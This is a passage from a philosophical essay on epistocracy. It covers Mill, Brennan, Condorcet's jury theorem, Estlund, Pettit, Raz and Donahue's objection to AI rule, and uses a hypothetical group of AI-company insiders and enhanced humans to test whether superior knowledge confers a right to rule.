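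Chiu and Taylor also notice that Mill makes the same slip about India and about extra votes at home. He starts by asking for people who are both wiser and morally better, then gradually stops mentioning morals and proposes exams, as though exams could identify good character too. He was much more suspicious of unchecked power when he wrote about husbands and wives.

The officials were also less reliably competent than the theory required. In Bengal, the British gave the land to the zamindars, mistaking them for landowners like those in England. An uneducated local farmer could have told the administrators that the zamindars collected rents for the ruler. The mistake left the peasants with landlords who did nothing to improve the land.

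Mill's harsher critics object to the whole arrangement. Uday Mehta argues that Mill put progress above consent and based each person's rights on judgements about the history of their whole people. Jennifer Pitts says he avoided asking whether colonial rule was inherently prone to abuse. In practice, the rulers both set the standard for self-government and judged whether their subjects met it. Mill also put English workers in the category of unready people, writing in 1839 of "the barbarians whom Universal Suffrage would let in".

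### Brennan's right to a competent electorate

The American philosopher Jason Brennan gave epistocracy a new argument, based on the rights of the people whom voters govern. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, works from what he calls the competence principle. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, quotes it and gives the example of a jury that convicts a woman because she is Romanian. Nobody would let that verdict stand, even if most other juries did their job well. The argument then goes roughly like this:

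1. A jury can take away someone's freedom or property, and the defendant can't opt out of the verdict.
2. Because so much is at stake and the state enforces the decision, the defendant has a right to competent and morally reasonable jurors.
3. Voters also make decisions with high stakes that the state forces on people, including those who voted the other way.
4. Citizens therefore have a right to a competent electorate.
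5. Many voters are ignorant, irrational or prejudiced, so elections in which everyone can vote often violate that right.
6. In most cases, only people who are competent enough should be able to vote.

Brennan compares bad voters to a surgeon who can't operate and a captain who can't navigate, and says nobody should be forced to put up with any of them (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Ballot Measures*, 2016). This is close to Plato's ship analogy, but Brennan gives the passengers a right to a good captain.

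Brennan admits that some of the people who lost their vote under epistocracy would have reasonable objections. Epistocracy would therefore break a rule he considers, that political power must be distributed in a way no reasonable person could object to. According to the abstract of *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he still thinks epistocracy is less unjust than democracy and likely to produce more just outcomes, "even if not perfectly just". The philosopher David Estlund thinks that expertise gives nobody a right to command.

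Even without that objection, step 6 doesn't follow from step 5. The competence principle can justify disqualifying an incompetent decision-maker, but it doesn't establish who should decide instead. If a judge finds that a jury was incompetent, for example, the defendant gets a new trial rather than a verdict from the smartest jurors. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* (2020) makes the related argument that restricting the vote can't guarantee a competent decision, and that it would be better for parties to offer sound policies so that voters face an easier choice.

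Step 5 rests on decades of surveys showing that many voters can't say who represents them, what the candidates have done in office or how the parties' programmes differ. In his 2016 book *Against Democracy*, Brennan divides citizens into three types. Hobbits don't follow politics, hooligans follow it the way fans follow a football team, and vulcans, who he thinks are very rare, weigh the evidence calmly.

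Ignorance like this is easy to explain. Suppose the right election result would be worth £10,000 to a voter who has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Voting well is then worth about a tenth of a penny to that voter, too little to justify an evening of reading party manifestos.

It is less clear how often ignorance makes people vote wrongly. The political scientists Doris Graber and Arthur Lupia argue that survey quizzes are a poor measure of what people know. Someone who can't name the finance minister may still know which party wants to cut pensions, or may take advice from a trade union that follows the subject. Studies also find political bias in nearly everyone, including experts, so an exam might not identify many people who reason impartially to put in charge.

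### Four ways to share out the power

Brennan's simplest proposal is to let people vote only if they pass an exam. The exam might cover basic economics, or who the candidates are and what they propose. Another proposal is Mill's system, in which everyone votes but more competent people get extra votes. In *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022), Kogelmann objects that being a competent voter includes being motivated to vote morally, which no exam can test. For example, someone who wanted to cheat pensioners could still get full marks.

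A third design, the epistocratic veto, keeps ordinary elections in which everyone can vote for the parliament. But a council of people who have passed a demanding exam can block the parliament's laws. The council can't pass laws itself, though it could presumably block a law that limited its own powers.

The last proposal, which Brennan calls government by simulated oracle, doesn't give anyone extra power directly. Researchers would survey people's political preferences, test their knowledge and record facts such as age, sex, income and race. They would then estimate how the whole country would vote if its demographic makeup stayed the same but everyone got a perfect score on the test.

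For example, suppose half a country's people live in cities and half in the countryside, and the country is deciding whether to build a rural railway. Among people with perfect scores, 70% of those in the countryside and 40% of those in cities want the railway, but 80% of perfect scorers live in cities. If only perfect scorers voted, support would be 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%, and the railway would lose. The simulation weights each group by its actual share of the population, which is half, so support is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 70% = 55%, and the railway wins.

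The public would find this result hard to challenge, because nobody actually cast the votes behind it. Whoever writes the test and chooses the statistical model also has a good deal of power.

### When many weak judges beat a few good ones

This view assumes that a group of better judges makes better decisions, but the French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows why that can be wrong. The theorem applies to votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and adding voters makes the majority more reliable.

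Suppose that three experts are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. A majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. For any odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is:

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

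With 11 experts, the majority is right about 92% of the time. With 1,001 ordinary voters who are each right only 53% of the time, the majority does better, at about 97%. But if each voter's accuracy is four percentage points lower, at 49%, the majority is right only about 26% of the time.

This is why it matters whether voters' mistakes are random. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters share systematic misconceptions about economics. If so, many of them could be less than 50% likely to answer the same question correctly, and the theorem would count against democracy.

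Real voters also don't make their errors independently, because they watch the same programmes and repeat what their friends say. We can model this simply by supposing that a single source sometimes decides everyone's vote and is right as often as one voter would be. The table shows how often the majority would then be right.

| Group | Source never decides | Decides 20% of the time | Decides 50% of the time | Always decides |
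|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 experts, each right 70% of the time | 92% | 88% | 81% | 70% |
| 1,001 voters, each right 53% of the time | 97% | 88% | 75% | 53% |
| 1,001 voters, each right 49% of the time | 26% | 31% | 38% | 49% |

All three figures move towards the accuracy of a single voter, because people who copy the same source add no new information. This lowers the accuracy of the two good groups and raises that of the bad one. The ordinary voters also lose their lead over the experts, since that lead came entirely from there being more of them.

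Experts can also share errors, since they may have gone to the same universities and learned the same theories. If eleven members of an enhanced minority ask the same AI system a question and accept its answer, they contribute only one independent opinion.

In her 2012 book *Democratic Reason*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore gives more weight to people's differences than to their numbers. She draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that under certain conditions a random group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best individual problem-solvers. The best often think alike and get stuck in the same place, whereas in a mixed group somebody can usually see the next step. Nobody can predict which points of view will help with the next political problem, so Landemore thinks it is safest to include everyone.

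Page also has a formula for estimates. The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the spread (variance) of those guesses. Suppose a pension reform will cost £100 billion. Three experts guess 118, 120 and 122, and three members of the public guess 60, 100 and 155. The average squared error is about 403 for the experts and 1,542 for the public, so the public's individual guesses are much worse on average. But the spread is only about 3 for the experts, compared with 1,517 for the public. As a result, the experts' average guess of 120 is £20 billion too high, while the public's average of 105 is only £5 billion too high.

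I chose those numbers to favour the public, so its mistakes cancel out. If all three had guessed far too low, their average would also have been far too low. Hong and Page also assume that the people in the random group are reasonably able, that somebody can improve on any answer short of the best, and that everyone agrees on which of two answers is better. Voters often disagree about which is better because they want different things.

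A radical gap would cause a further problem for Landemore's argument, because a mixed group benefits from a good idea only if its other members can recognise it as good. Parliament's economists might have very different backgrounds and still be unable to tell whether the company's scheme was better than their own.

### Who passes the test

In most countries, even a well-designed exam would probably pass richer people and members of the dominant ethnic group more often, because they have better access to education. The demographic objection is that these voters may have blind spots or prejudices that cancel out what they know. Brennan replies that people mostly don't vote out of self-interest, so a well-off electorate wouldn't simply look after itself.

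Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, think this reply is too narrow. They accept that knowledge makes a person more likely to vote correctly, by whatever standard the epistocrat prefers, but deny that knowledgeable people must therefore vote better than others. They compare knowledge to statins, which reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people already at high risk. Whatever leads people to become well informed could likewise make them worse voters in some other way.

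One candidate is partisanship. A single vote almost never matters, so the people who bother to study politics may be those who enjoy winning arguments. Suppose half the population is ideological in this way and the other half is apathetic. Knowing enough to pass the test makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to vote correctly, but being ideological makes them 20 points less likely to do so.

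| | Pass the test | Correct if they pass | Correct if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological voters | 90% | 45% | 35% |
| Apathetic voters | 10% | 65% | 55% |

Nine out of ten people who pass are ideological. Ideological people who pass vote correctly 45% of the time and the others 65%, so those who pass average 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 65 = 47%, compared with 50% for the whole population. The informed electorate does worse even though knowledge makes everyone more likely to vote correctly. If 1,001 people who passed voted independently, the majority would be right only about 3% of the time.

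The invented figures show only that this is possible. But Ingham and Wiens claim just that nobody has given a good reason to expect epistocracy to do better, not that it would do worse. The excluded voters don't need to be wise to make the better choice. A minority group might distrust a party because of the party's past, and that distrust could, by luck, lead them to the better choice this year.

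The simulated oracle can correct only for traits that researchers record, such as race and income. Two women of the same age, race and income may differ in ambition, or in how much they enjoy political arguments, and those traits could affect both their test scores and their votes. Ingham and Wiens think a lottery would work better. If officials picked citizens at random and trained them all, without excluding anyone who failed a test, the group would still resemble the rest of the population. Citizens' assemblies whose members are chosen at random use much the same idea.

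Their objection doesn't rule out using experts. Engineers should choose between two designs for a bridge, because their class or political views are unlikely to affect which one they think will stand, and the people in charge can exclude engineers with a financial interest. Whether the pension fund will run out of money is also mostly a technical question, though a very hard one. But how much today's workers should pay so that today's pensioners can have more is a political question, and people's answers may well depend on who they are.

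The philosopher Adam Gibbons replied in 2025 that the same reasoning also counts against democracy. People who would gain power from a wider franchise might have their own biases that cancel out whatever they added. If we already lived in an epistocracy, we would have no better reason to expect good decisions from universal suffrage. Gibbons points out that the same doubt applies to the historical argument that giving women the vote would lead to better decisions, though arguments from justice would be unaffected. He thinks it also applies to proposals to give young people more votes, or to put central banks under more democratic control.

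Ingham and Wiens would accept much of this, since they say their objection gives no reason to endorse universal suffrage. But the effect of their objection depends heavily on who already holds power. In a democracy, an enhanced minority would need to show that giving it power would improve decisions. If it already had power, the people trying to remove it would need to show that removing it would improve decisions, and they might not be able to. They would need a different argument, such as one about rights or about the danger of rulers whom nobody can remove.

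### When wealth or an employer picks the elite

The demographic objection is especially serious for the enhanced minorities most likely to appear soon. An exam at least selects people for something they know. The three hundred insiders have their advantage because a particular company hired them, and the parents who buy embryo selection have theirs because they could afford it. Wealth and employment also affect what people want from politics. Someone who owns shares in an AI company will probably have views on how to tax it, and working there may change what seems normal or urgent.

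Selected groups can have unusual values, as the Cornell MBA students did on redistribution. We don't know whether AI researchers or rich parents would differ from the public in the same way, but it would be surprising if they had exactly the public's priorities.

Statistical correction wouldn't help much here. To simulate how pensioners would vote if they had the company's AI, researchers would need to observe some pensioners who have it. If there are none, researchers can only guess by extrapolating from employees. A few retired executives with access wouldn't be a good substitute for people who live on the state pension.

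Mill's version of epistocracy would also exclude such a group. He rejected wealth as a basis for extra votes and insisted that anyone able enough could qualify for them, but a pensioner can't gain access to a private AI system by studying hard. An exam taken with the system's help might also measure the system more than the person using it.

Supporters of epistocracy have a good reply, which is that the gain in ability might outweigh the bias. If knowledge added 40 points instead of 10 in the example above, the people who passed would vote correctly 77% of the time, compared with 65% for the whole population. A strong enough AI might give its users a similar advantage on many questions, and ignoring their advice would be foolish.

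But the example treats bias as a mistake that knowledge can make up for. If the insiders want something different from what pensioners want, a stronger AI will mostly make them better at getting it. They might design a scheme that never runs out of money but makes pensioners carry all the risk.

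## The view that superior knowledge gives no right to rule

Suppose the three hundred insiders understand pensions better than anyone else and sincerely want pensioners to live well. Then suppose they stop waiting for parliament and start running the pension system themselves. Many political philosophers think this would be wrong even if every pension arrived on time and was bigger than before. They disagree about why, which matters because only some of their objections would still apply if the rulers were good enough.

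### The expert and the boss

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts more of the case for epistocracy than many democrats do. He agrees that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others. But he denies that this knowledge gives them the right to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy.

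A surgeon is allowed to operate because the patient has agreed to it, so the fact that most patients do what doctors say doesn't show that expertise gives a right to rule. A surgeon who notices a dangerous lump on a stranger can't force him to have surgery, however accurate the diagnosis. Most people have never consented to their government, so its power needs some other basis, and Estlund thinks expertise isn't enough.

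He distinguishes authority from legitimacy, and a ruler might lack either. Authority is the moral power to create duties by giving orders. Legitimacy is the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing those orders. If the insiders told a bus driver to pay more into the new scheme, their authority would depend on whether he then had a duty to pay, and their legitimacy on whether they could rightly fine him for refusing. They could be right about the contributions and still lack both authority and legitimacy.

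In an online debate with Estlund, the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks voters share systematic errors, replies that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us" (*The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, Cato Unbound, 2006). He has a point, and a commenter at Econlib (2011) added that being a non-expert can't justify power over others either. So identifying the expert/boss fallacy shows that anyone who wants to rule, including a majority, has to offer a further justification, not that the majority should rule.

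### A justification that people could accept

Estlund answers that nobody may rule others without a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. He calls this the qualified acceptability requirement. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, so a man who thinks his race should rule the others can't block a justification by rejecting it. But many mistaken views do qualify. Estlund says that even if God spoke directly to the pope, it wouldn't follow that a state could force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine.

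Religion also shows the problem with letting people rule because they know more. If greater knowledge were enough to justify ruling, followers of the true religion, whichever it is, should rule everyone who honestly doubts it. Hardly anyone would agree to that without knowing which religion is true.

Experts fail the requirement because reasonable people can doubt that they would govern better. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund says it is enough that some reasonable citizens could, given the history, doubt the benefits of giving graduates or economists more power. He doesn't say whether there is strong reason for such doubts, which include the demographic objection. A pensioner who notices that the insiders all own shares in the same company could question their scheme without being crazy or vicious.

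Estlund still has to explain why a majority may rule. Fairness can't be the whole reason, because tossing a coin is just as fair and much cheaper than an election. He thinks people wouldn't accept government by coin toss because they expect a political procedure to involve some intelligence. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer has to keep a convicted prisoner locked up even if he privately thinks the jury was wrong, partly because trials are a reasonably good way of finding out who is guilty. Democracy likewise only has to do better than chance, and better than any other system acceptable to all qualified points of view. If it does, a citizen may have a duty to pay a tax even when it is somewhat higher than it should be.

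Nobody asked that citizen to consent to the system, but Estlund thinks it would have been wrong to refuse. He compares this to refusing to help clean out a friend's garage after the friend has helped you a lot. He argues that a wrongful refusal doesn't release the person from the duty.

Critics think Estlund hasn't done enough to support the requirement itself. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), he notes that David Copp calls one of its main features a "stipulation" and that Gerald Gaus finds the argument for it "very modest". In *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), Estlund asks of his own view why it is so important to satisfy people who may be mistaken, if this means giving up much better and more just decisions. He leaves the question open.

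An enhanced minority would make the question harder. If experts can improve pensions by 2%, little is lost by waiting until everyone reasonable can accept their rule. But if they could prevent a famine, a million people might die during the wait. Requiring this acceptance seems plausible as a strong presumption, but hard to defend as a rule that holds whatever the consequences.

### Brennan's and Mulligan's replies

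Brennan denies that he commits the expert/boss fallacy, and his answer to Estlund's charge works. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he relies on what he calls the anti-authority tenet, which holds that ignorance, incompetence or moral unreasonableness can justify denying someone power over others. Similarly, a passenger can tell a drunk to get out of the driver's seat without claiming a right to drive.

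But Brennan's argument gives an enhanced minority very little support. He wants to exclude people who fall below a standard of competence, not everyone who is less competent than somebody else. A voter who was competent the day before the company switched on its AI is just as competent the day after. She might still fall below the standard if political decisions became so complicated that nobody could make them without the AI. But then insiders who can't follow the AI's reasoning would fall below the standard too.

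Even if a voter exam would break the acceptability requirement, Brennan thinks the injustice would be mild. He compares the exam to the minimum voting age. Some seventeen-year-olds would vote more sensibly than many adults, and a reasonable person could suspect older voters of running up debts for the young to pay. Yet few people consider the voting age a terrible injustice. Brennan says an exam would be about as bad as the voting age, whereas universal suffrage is about as bad as enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent.

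The comparison is reasonable for an exam, because people turn eighteen eventually and nearly anyone could study for the test. It doesn't work for an enhanced minority, because people can't join one by waiting or studying, and embryo selection comes too late for anyone already born.

The American philosopher Thomas Mulligan gives a different reply in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*. He proposes a "viability constraint", under which an objection to one form of government can't be sound if it would also rule out every other plausible form. He thinks the demographic objection fails this test. Estlund lets citizens reject epistocracy because educated voters might have some hidden bias, even if nobody can test for the bias or say what it is. But a citizen could also suspect the whole electorate of a hidden bias, and there is evidence that the electorate is biased. Caplan's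 surveys suggest that the public underestimates the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, and several studies found that racism cost Barack Obama votes in 2008.

Mulligan says that if vague suspicions are enough to rule out a government, they rule out every government, and everyone should be an anarchist. People could avoid this conclusion by giving up on general acceptability, but he would rather define a reasonable objection more strictly, so that it requires at least some evidence.

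Estlund expected something like this and argued that equal voting is the default. He reasoned that someone who loses one vote under majority rule may win the next, but unequal votes put some people formally and permanently under others. Mulligan replies that unelected government agencies already have a lot of power over citizens. He also says that if coercion is what needs justifying, the default should be no government at all.

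His example of the agencies isn't very convincing, because voters can elect a legislature that abolishes an agency. His point about the default is stronger, but even someone who starts from anarchy could think that permanent rule by one group is harder to justify than rule by changing majorities. So Mulligan rebuts objections based on unnamed biases, and critics of an enhanced minority should point to something definite, such as what its members own or how they differ from the public on redistribution. He doesn't rebut the objection to permanent rule, which applies much better to an enhanced minority than to people who have passed an exam.

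### Seeing that one counts as an equal

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democracy on public equality. According to Rost, this requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Estlund explains that, for Christiano, an equal share of power over decisions publicly acknowledges that the political system gives everyone's interests equal regard. This matters even if voters aren't wise. In a passage Brennan quotes, Christiano himself finds it hard to see how citizens could meet "even moderate standards" in their beliefs about how to achieve their political aims.

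Suppose two bus drivers retire after forty years on the same route, and the new scheme pays one of them £90 a month less. The insiders explain that the difference corrects for something on page 31,000. This is true, and the scheme does give both drivers equal weight, but the driver who gets less can't tell the correction from favouritism. On Christiano's view, that is a fault in the scheme, even though its designers meant well and got the sums right. Making the scheme simpler might fix it.

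According to Kuljanin, epistocrats answer that a society can show people they are equals without giving them equal political rights. For example, courts could treat everyone alike, and every pensioner could get the same flat payment. Those would be real signs of respect, though it would be odd to tell people they are equals in every way except that others decide what happens to them. Public equality also has a drawback, since it can favour a pension scheme that people understand over one that would pay them more, and it isn't obvious how much money pensioners should give up for a scheme they understand.

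### The kindly master

Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as the absence of domination explains what could be wrong with a ruler who treats everyone well. Suppose an enslaved man has a kindly master who never beats him, lets him choose his work and gives him a comfortable room. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, the man would be nearly free. But the master could sell him tomorrow, so the man watches the master's moods and laughs at his jokes. Pettit would say that the master dominates the man because the man has no control over the master's power to interfere.

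A master would still be a master even if he were kinder or knew exactly what was good for the man under him. The man needs a right to leave and a court that will enforce it. Pensioners who depended on the insiders' good intentions would likewise be under their domination, even if the insiders never missed a payment. Pettit's objection is one of the strongest against an enhanced minority because it still applies if we grant that the minority is both able and kind.

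According to Rost, Pettit thinks state coercion isn't domination if citizens have "equally shared control" over the people in power. Estlund isn't persuaded that democracy achieves this. Someone who votes against a tax and loses still has to pay it, so under democracy each person remains subject to everyone else. He thinks democracy is special because this subjection is roughly symmetrical, meaning that nobody has legal power over another person that the other person doesn't also have over them.

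Giving some people extra votes would break this symmetry, and so would exempting them from the laws. If the insiders never rely on a state pension, they have power over pensioners that pensioners don't have over them, even if everyone has one vote.

Estlund doesn't think one-sided rule is always wrong. He compares it to paternalism, which usually means restricting people's choices for their own good. Parents may do this to young children because the children aren't competent to decide and the parents can prevent serious mistakes. But a brilliant woman may not run her competent neighbour's life just because she would run it better. A vote, however, also affects other people, so Estlund thinks the claim to a vote is weaker than the claim to run one's own life. If democratic decisions were disastrous and an epistocracy could avoid the disasters, Pettit and other defenders of political equality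 would have to explain why that didn't justify epistocracy.

### Whether anyone is fit to be a guardian

The American political scientist Robert Dahl criticised what he called guardianship, the idea that a class of people with superior knowledge should govern. As Rost summarises it, Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone could have in practice, and that no identifiable group had shown the necessary competence. *Political Authority and Expertise* adds that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise.

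This objection depends on what people are like, so enhancement could weaken it. Rost asks whether Dahl's critique would still hold against a superintelligence that had the knowledge human guardians lack. A strong enough AI might also give an enhanced minority much of that knowledge, but it wouldn't make them virtuous. Their goodwill is only an assumption here. In practice, someone would have to check for it, and check again whenever the group recruited a member or handed over to successors.

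### When it makes sense to obey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had a more favourable view of obeying people who know better. On his service conception of authority, as Rost describes it, an authority is legitimate when following its orders helps people do what they already have reason to do. For example, a swimmer already has a reason not to drown. When a lifeguard puts up a red flag, the swimmer is safer staying out of the water than guessing at the currents, even if the lifeguard doesn't explain the danger.

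This would suit the insiders much better than Estlund's requirement, because they would only have to show that pensioners do better by following the scheme, not make forty thousand pages understandable. But the scheme would have to serve reasons that pensioners already have, so the insiders couldn't use it to make the country richer at pensioners' expense and claim authority because they are good at economics. They would have authority only on matters where they did better than people deciding for themselves.

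According to *Political Authority and Expertise*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz doesn't distinguish clearly enough between expertise and authority. The swimmer would be foolish to ignore the flag, but that doesn't obviously mean she owes the lifeguard obedience. Estlund would presumably say much the same. Even if Raz has an answer, people still need a way to know when an authority is good enough to follow. Rost says they must be able to judge its track record independently, even if they don't understand its reasoning.

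The public can test the insiders' claim to better judgment more easily for some decisions than for others. Suppose ordinary people would get a certain kind of decision right 60% of the time, and the insiders say they get it right 90% of the time. If the insiders then get at least nine out of ten right, that is good evidence for their claim. A group that is right 90% of the time has about a 74% chance of doing this well, compared with about 5% for a group that is right 60% of the time. If the decisions were made one after another and each took a year to show results, the public could find out within ten years. But a pension scheme takes thirty years to show results, so testing ten of them this way would take three hundred years.

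The insiders could instead offer their record on judgments that can be checked sooner, such as forecasts of next year's tax revenue. That record would help to the extent that pensions require the same skills. The public would also need to judge the results independently of the insiders, and this may be impossible if the gap between the two groups is radical.

Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's authority has to make up for some failing in the person who obeys, and that it is justified only if obeying doesn't leave that person with very similar problems. Someone with a poor sense of direction can follow a satnav, because noticing whether one has arrived doesn't take a sense of direction. But someone who can't tell good financial advice from bad may be no better at choosing a financial adviser.

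*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises a related worry about superintelligent AI. Citizens in a community of relative equals authorise their leaders on conditions, but nobody would feel qualified to resist a judgement that everyone considered superintelligent, so the citizens would end up deferring blindly. The paper recommends that people use AI to help them work out what they collectively think, without making its conclusions binding. The insiders could similarly publish their scheme as advice and leave the decision to parliament. People who trusted the insiders could then argue for the scheme without anyone needing a right to rule.

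### A people's own moral record

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025), Sean Donahue, a philosopher at the Australian National University, imagines an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any person or group of people. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by such an AI.

Some of these objections would fail against Donahue's AI ruler. The demographic objection is about the kinds of people who pass exams, so it doesn't apply to an AI. The argument that a diverse crowd can beat the experts fails because Donahue defines the AI as better than any crowd. And as long as nobody owns or controls the AI, no citizen has power over another. But Pettit's objection still seems to apply, because the AI could interfere with people who had no control over it.

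Donahue's own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people as a whole enough opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose a country argues for thirty years about whether to close its cruel orphanages, and finally votes to close them. Its citizens have done something together that they can be proud of. If an AI had ordered the closures in the first year, the children would have been better off, and citizens could still have been honest and generous in their own lives, but collectively they would only have done as they were told.

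The orphanage example also shows the obvious problem with the objection. Thousands of children would have suffered for another twenty-nine years, and they might not value their country's moral achievement. Donahue could reply that a people needs only adequate opportunity, so it might leave the worst injustices to the AI and decide other things for itself. But the worst injustices are often the ones a people would be proudest of having ended.

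It is also unclear who loses the achievement. Estlund, writing about collective self-government, says that even if a group can be a genuine agent, it may not matter morally apart from its members. If it doesn't, Donahue would need to explain what individual citizens lose. Perhaps they lose the chance to take part in something good that none of them could have done alone. That seems worth something, though probably less than avoiding a famine.

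Donahue directs his objection at every form of epistocracy, which would include rule by enhanced humans. The objection is in one way weaker against enhanced rulers, because they are still part of the people. Citizens take pride in what their country's scientists do, even though most of them contributed only their taxes. If an enhanced minority ended child poverty, the unenhanced might feel that their country had done it.

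But they would have a better claim to that pride if they had some part in the decision. If the East India Company had governed India brilliantly, Indians would have been better off, but the credit would have belonged to the Company. The enhanced are closer to the people they rule because they are fellow citizens, but their rule would again give some citizens power over others, which raises objections that an AI with no owner would avoid.

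How much the unenhanced lose would depend on what they still decide. If the public chose how much workers should pay and how poor to let pensioners become, and the insiders only worked out how to meet those goals, the result would be partly the public's achievement. If the insiders chose the goals too, pensioners would have no role beyond receiving the money.

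## The view that the enhanced would treat others as wards or lesser beings

If the three hundred insiders ran pensioners' finances without asking them, the pensioners would be something like wards, people whose guardians make decisions for them. A guardian can do this simply because they believe the ward can't manage alone, without thinking that the ward matters less than anyone else. Some philosophers think enhanced people could one day be right to believe that everyone else can't manage alone. Others consider the worse possibility that the enhanced would count for more morally, much as most people think humans count for more than animals.

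### Wikler's argument from competence

Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, summarise an argument by the American philosopher Daniel Wikler. Wikler points out that egalitarians believe all competent adults should have the same civic status, which is compatible with some people being cleverer than others. This excludes adults whom a court or doctor judges incompetent. Societies may stop them from voting or making certain financial decisions, and sometimes from going where they like. Hardly anyone objects to this in the most serious cases.

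Wikler then imagines a large population of enhanced people who are as far above today's normal adult as that adult is above someone now judged incompetent, and asks whether they could restrict normal adults in the same way. On a threshold view of competence, a person who can do enough keeps full civic status however clever other people become, while on a relative view that status depends on how the person compares with others. Wikler tentatively concludes that the enhanced could impose such restrictions, at least in some circumstances, and might even have a duty to do so.

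The threshold view seems to protect normal adults only as long as they stay above the threshold, which Wikler thinks reflects the demands of ordinary life. Someone who copes well on a farm may be unable to manage the leases and credit agreements of New York. If an enhanced majority made life much more complicated, today's normal adults could fall below the threshold without becoming less intelligent.

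Suppose a man signs a hundred contracts a year, and each bad one costs him £200.

| | Bad contracts a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with today's contracts | 2 | £400 |
| Alone, with harder contracts | 30 | £6,000 |
| Harder contracts, with a guardian who signs for him | 1 | £200 |
| Harder contracts, with an adviser who charges £500 | 5 | £1,500 |

Today, even a perfect guardian could save him only £400 a year, which is a poor return for losing control of his own affairs. Once the contracts get harder, a guardian saves him £5,800, but an adviser saves him £4,500 and he still makes his own decisions. In this example, most of the benefit comes from help he could refuse. So even if Wikler is right that harder lives make people less competent, it doesn't follow that someone else should take over.

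### When the enhanced are few

Wikler's argument is much weaker if the enhanced are a minority, because everyday life would probably stay manageable for the normal majority. Shops, banks and tax offices have to deal with the general public, and a bank whose contracts only 1% of people understood would lose most of its customers.

Who bears the burden also depends on how many people are enhanced. If ninety in every hundred were, keeping everything simple for the other ten might deprive the ninety of a great deal. If only one were, the other ninety-nine would have to give up some independence so that one person could have more complicated institutions.

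The exception is an institution that people can't avoid. If the three hundred insiders replaced a simple state pension with a forty-thousand-page scheme, pensioners would no longer understand their pensions. But the insiders could hardly use that incompetence as a reason to take control, because they would have caused it.

Enhanced people might also shut others out without claiming to do it for the others' good. Thomas Douglas, one of the four philosophers behind the civic virtue argument, describes this possibility in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (2015). Normal adults run political systems that young children and some cognitively disabled adults can't take part in, and much more able beings might claim the same right to set up systems too complex for the rest of us. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, reports that the American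 philosopher Allen Buchanan shares this worry and compares the situation to a card game, where bridge players can reasonably leave out people who only know the children's game Go Fish. That seems fair when the people left out can play something else, but much less fair in politics, where they would still be bound by decisions about matters such as their taxes.

In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) questions whether a decent democracy could prevent such a split by giving everyone access to enhancement. He imagines a liberal state where genetic enhancements are safe, affordable and voluntary, but many people distrust the government, scientists and large companies. Some of them refuse the enhancements, as some people refused COVID-19 vaccines. Better-educated parents find the technology easier to understand, so their children get more of the benefits, and the gap grows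 without anyone planning it.

In that society, the enhanced could treat the refusal as evidence that the others can't look after themselves. Some refusals might be foolish, but people also refuse things because they have other values or good reasons for distrust. The enhanced would benefit from mistaking these refusals for foolish ones.

### Whether a fixed line can hold

In a 2023 reply to Wikler, the philosopher Gentzel argues that classical liberalism would protect normal adults. It lets competent people restrict incompetent people for their own good. But a guardian's authority comes from the ward's inability to make competent decisions, so enhanced people wouldn't gain authority over competent adults by making better decisions.

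Wikler can ask why the line for "good enough" should stay where it is now. Normal adults drew it just below themselves. If they would move it today to protect someone from ruin, refusing to move it when they are the ones who need protecting looks self-serving.

One answer is to define competence by what it takes to make a decision one's own. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 does roughly this. Under the Act, people can make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it and communicate a choice. The law presumes that adults can do this, and an unwise choice isn't enough to prove otherwise. A woman who understands that an operation would probably save her life can still refuse it, even if a doctor with twice her intelligence might choose better, since the doctor's choice wouldn't be her own.

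This works well for decisions about where to live, whom to marry or whether to have surgery. An enhanced neighbour might know more about the risks, but that wouldn't change what the person choosing has to understand. This works less well for the pension scheme, where the relevant information could run to forty thousand pages. The decision requires the same four abilities, but applying them takes much more intelligence, so the line isn't completely fixed.

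The English law also says that people don't lack understanding if they can follow an explanation suited to them, such as one in simple language. A pensioner might only need to know how much she'll probably get, what could go wrong and whether she can leave, not how the scheme interacts with the bond market. If nobody can explain those basics to her, the problem may be the scheme rather than her understanding.

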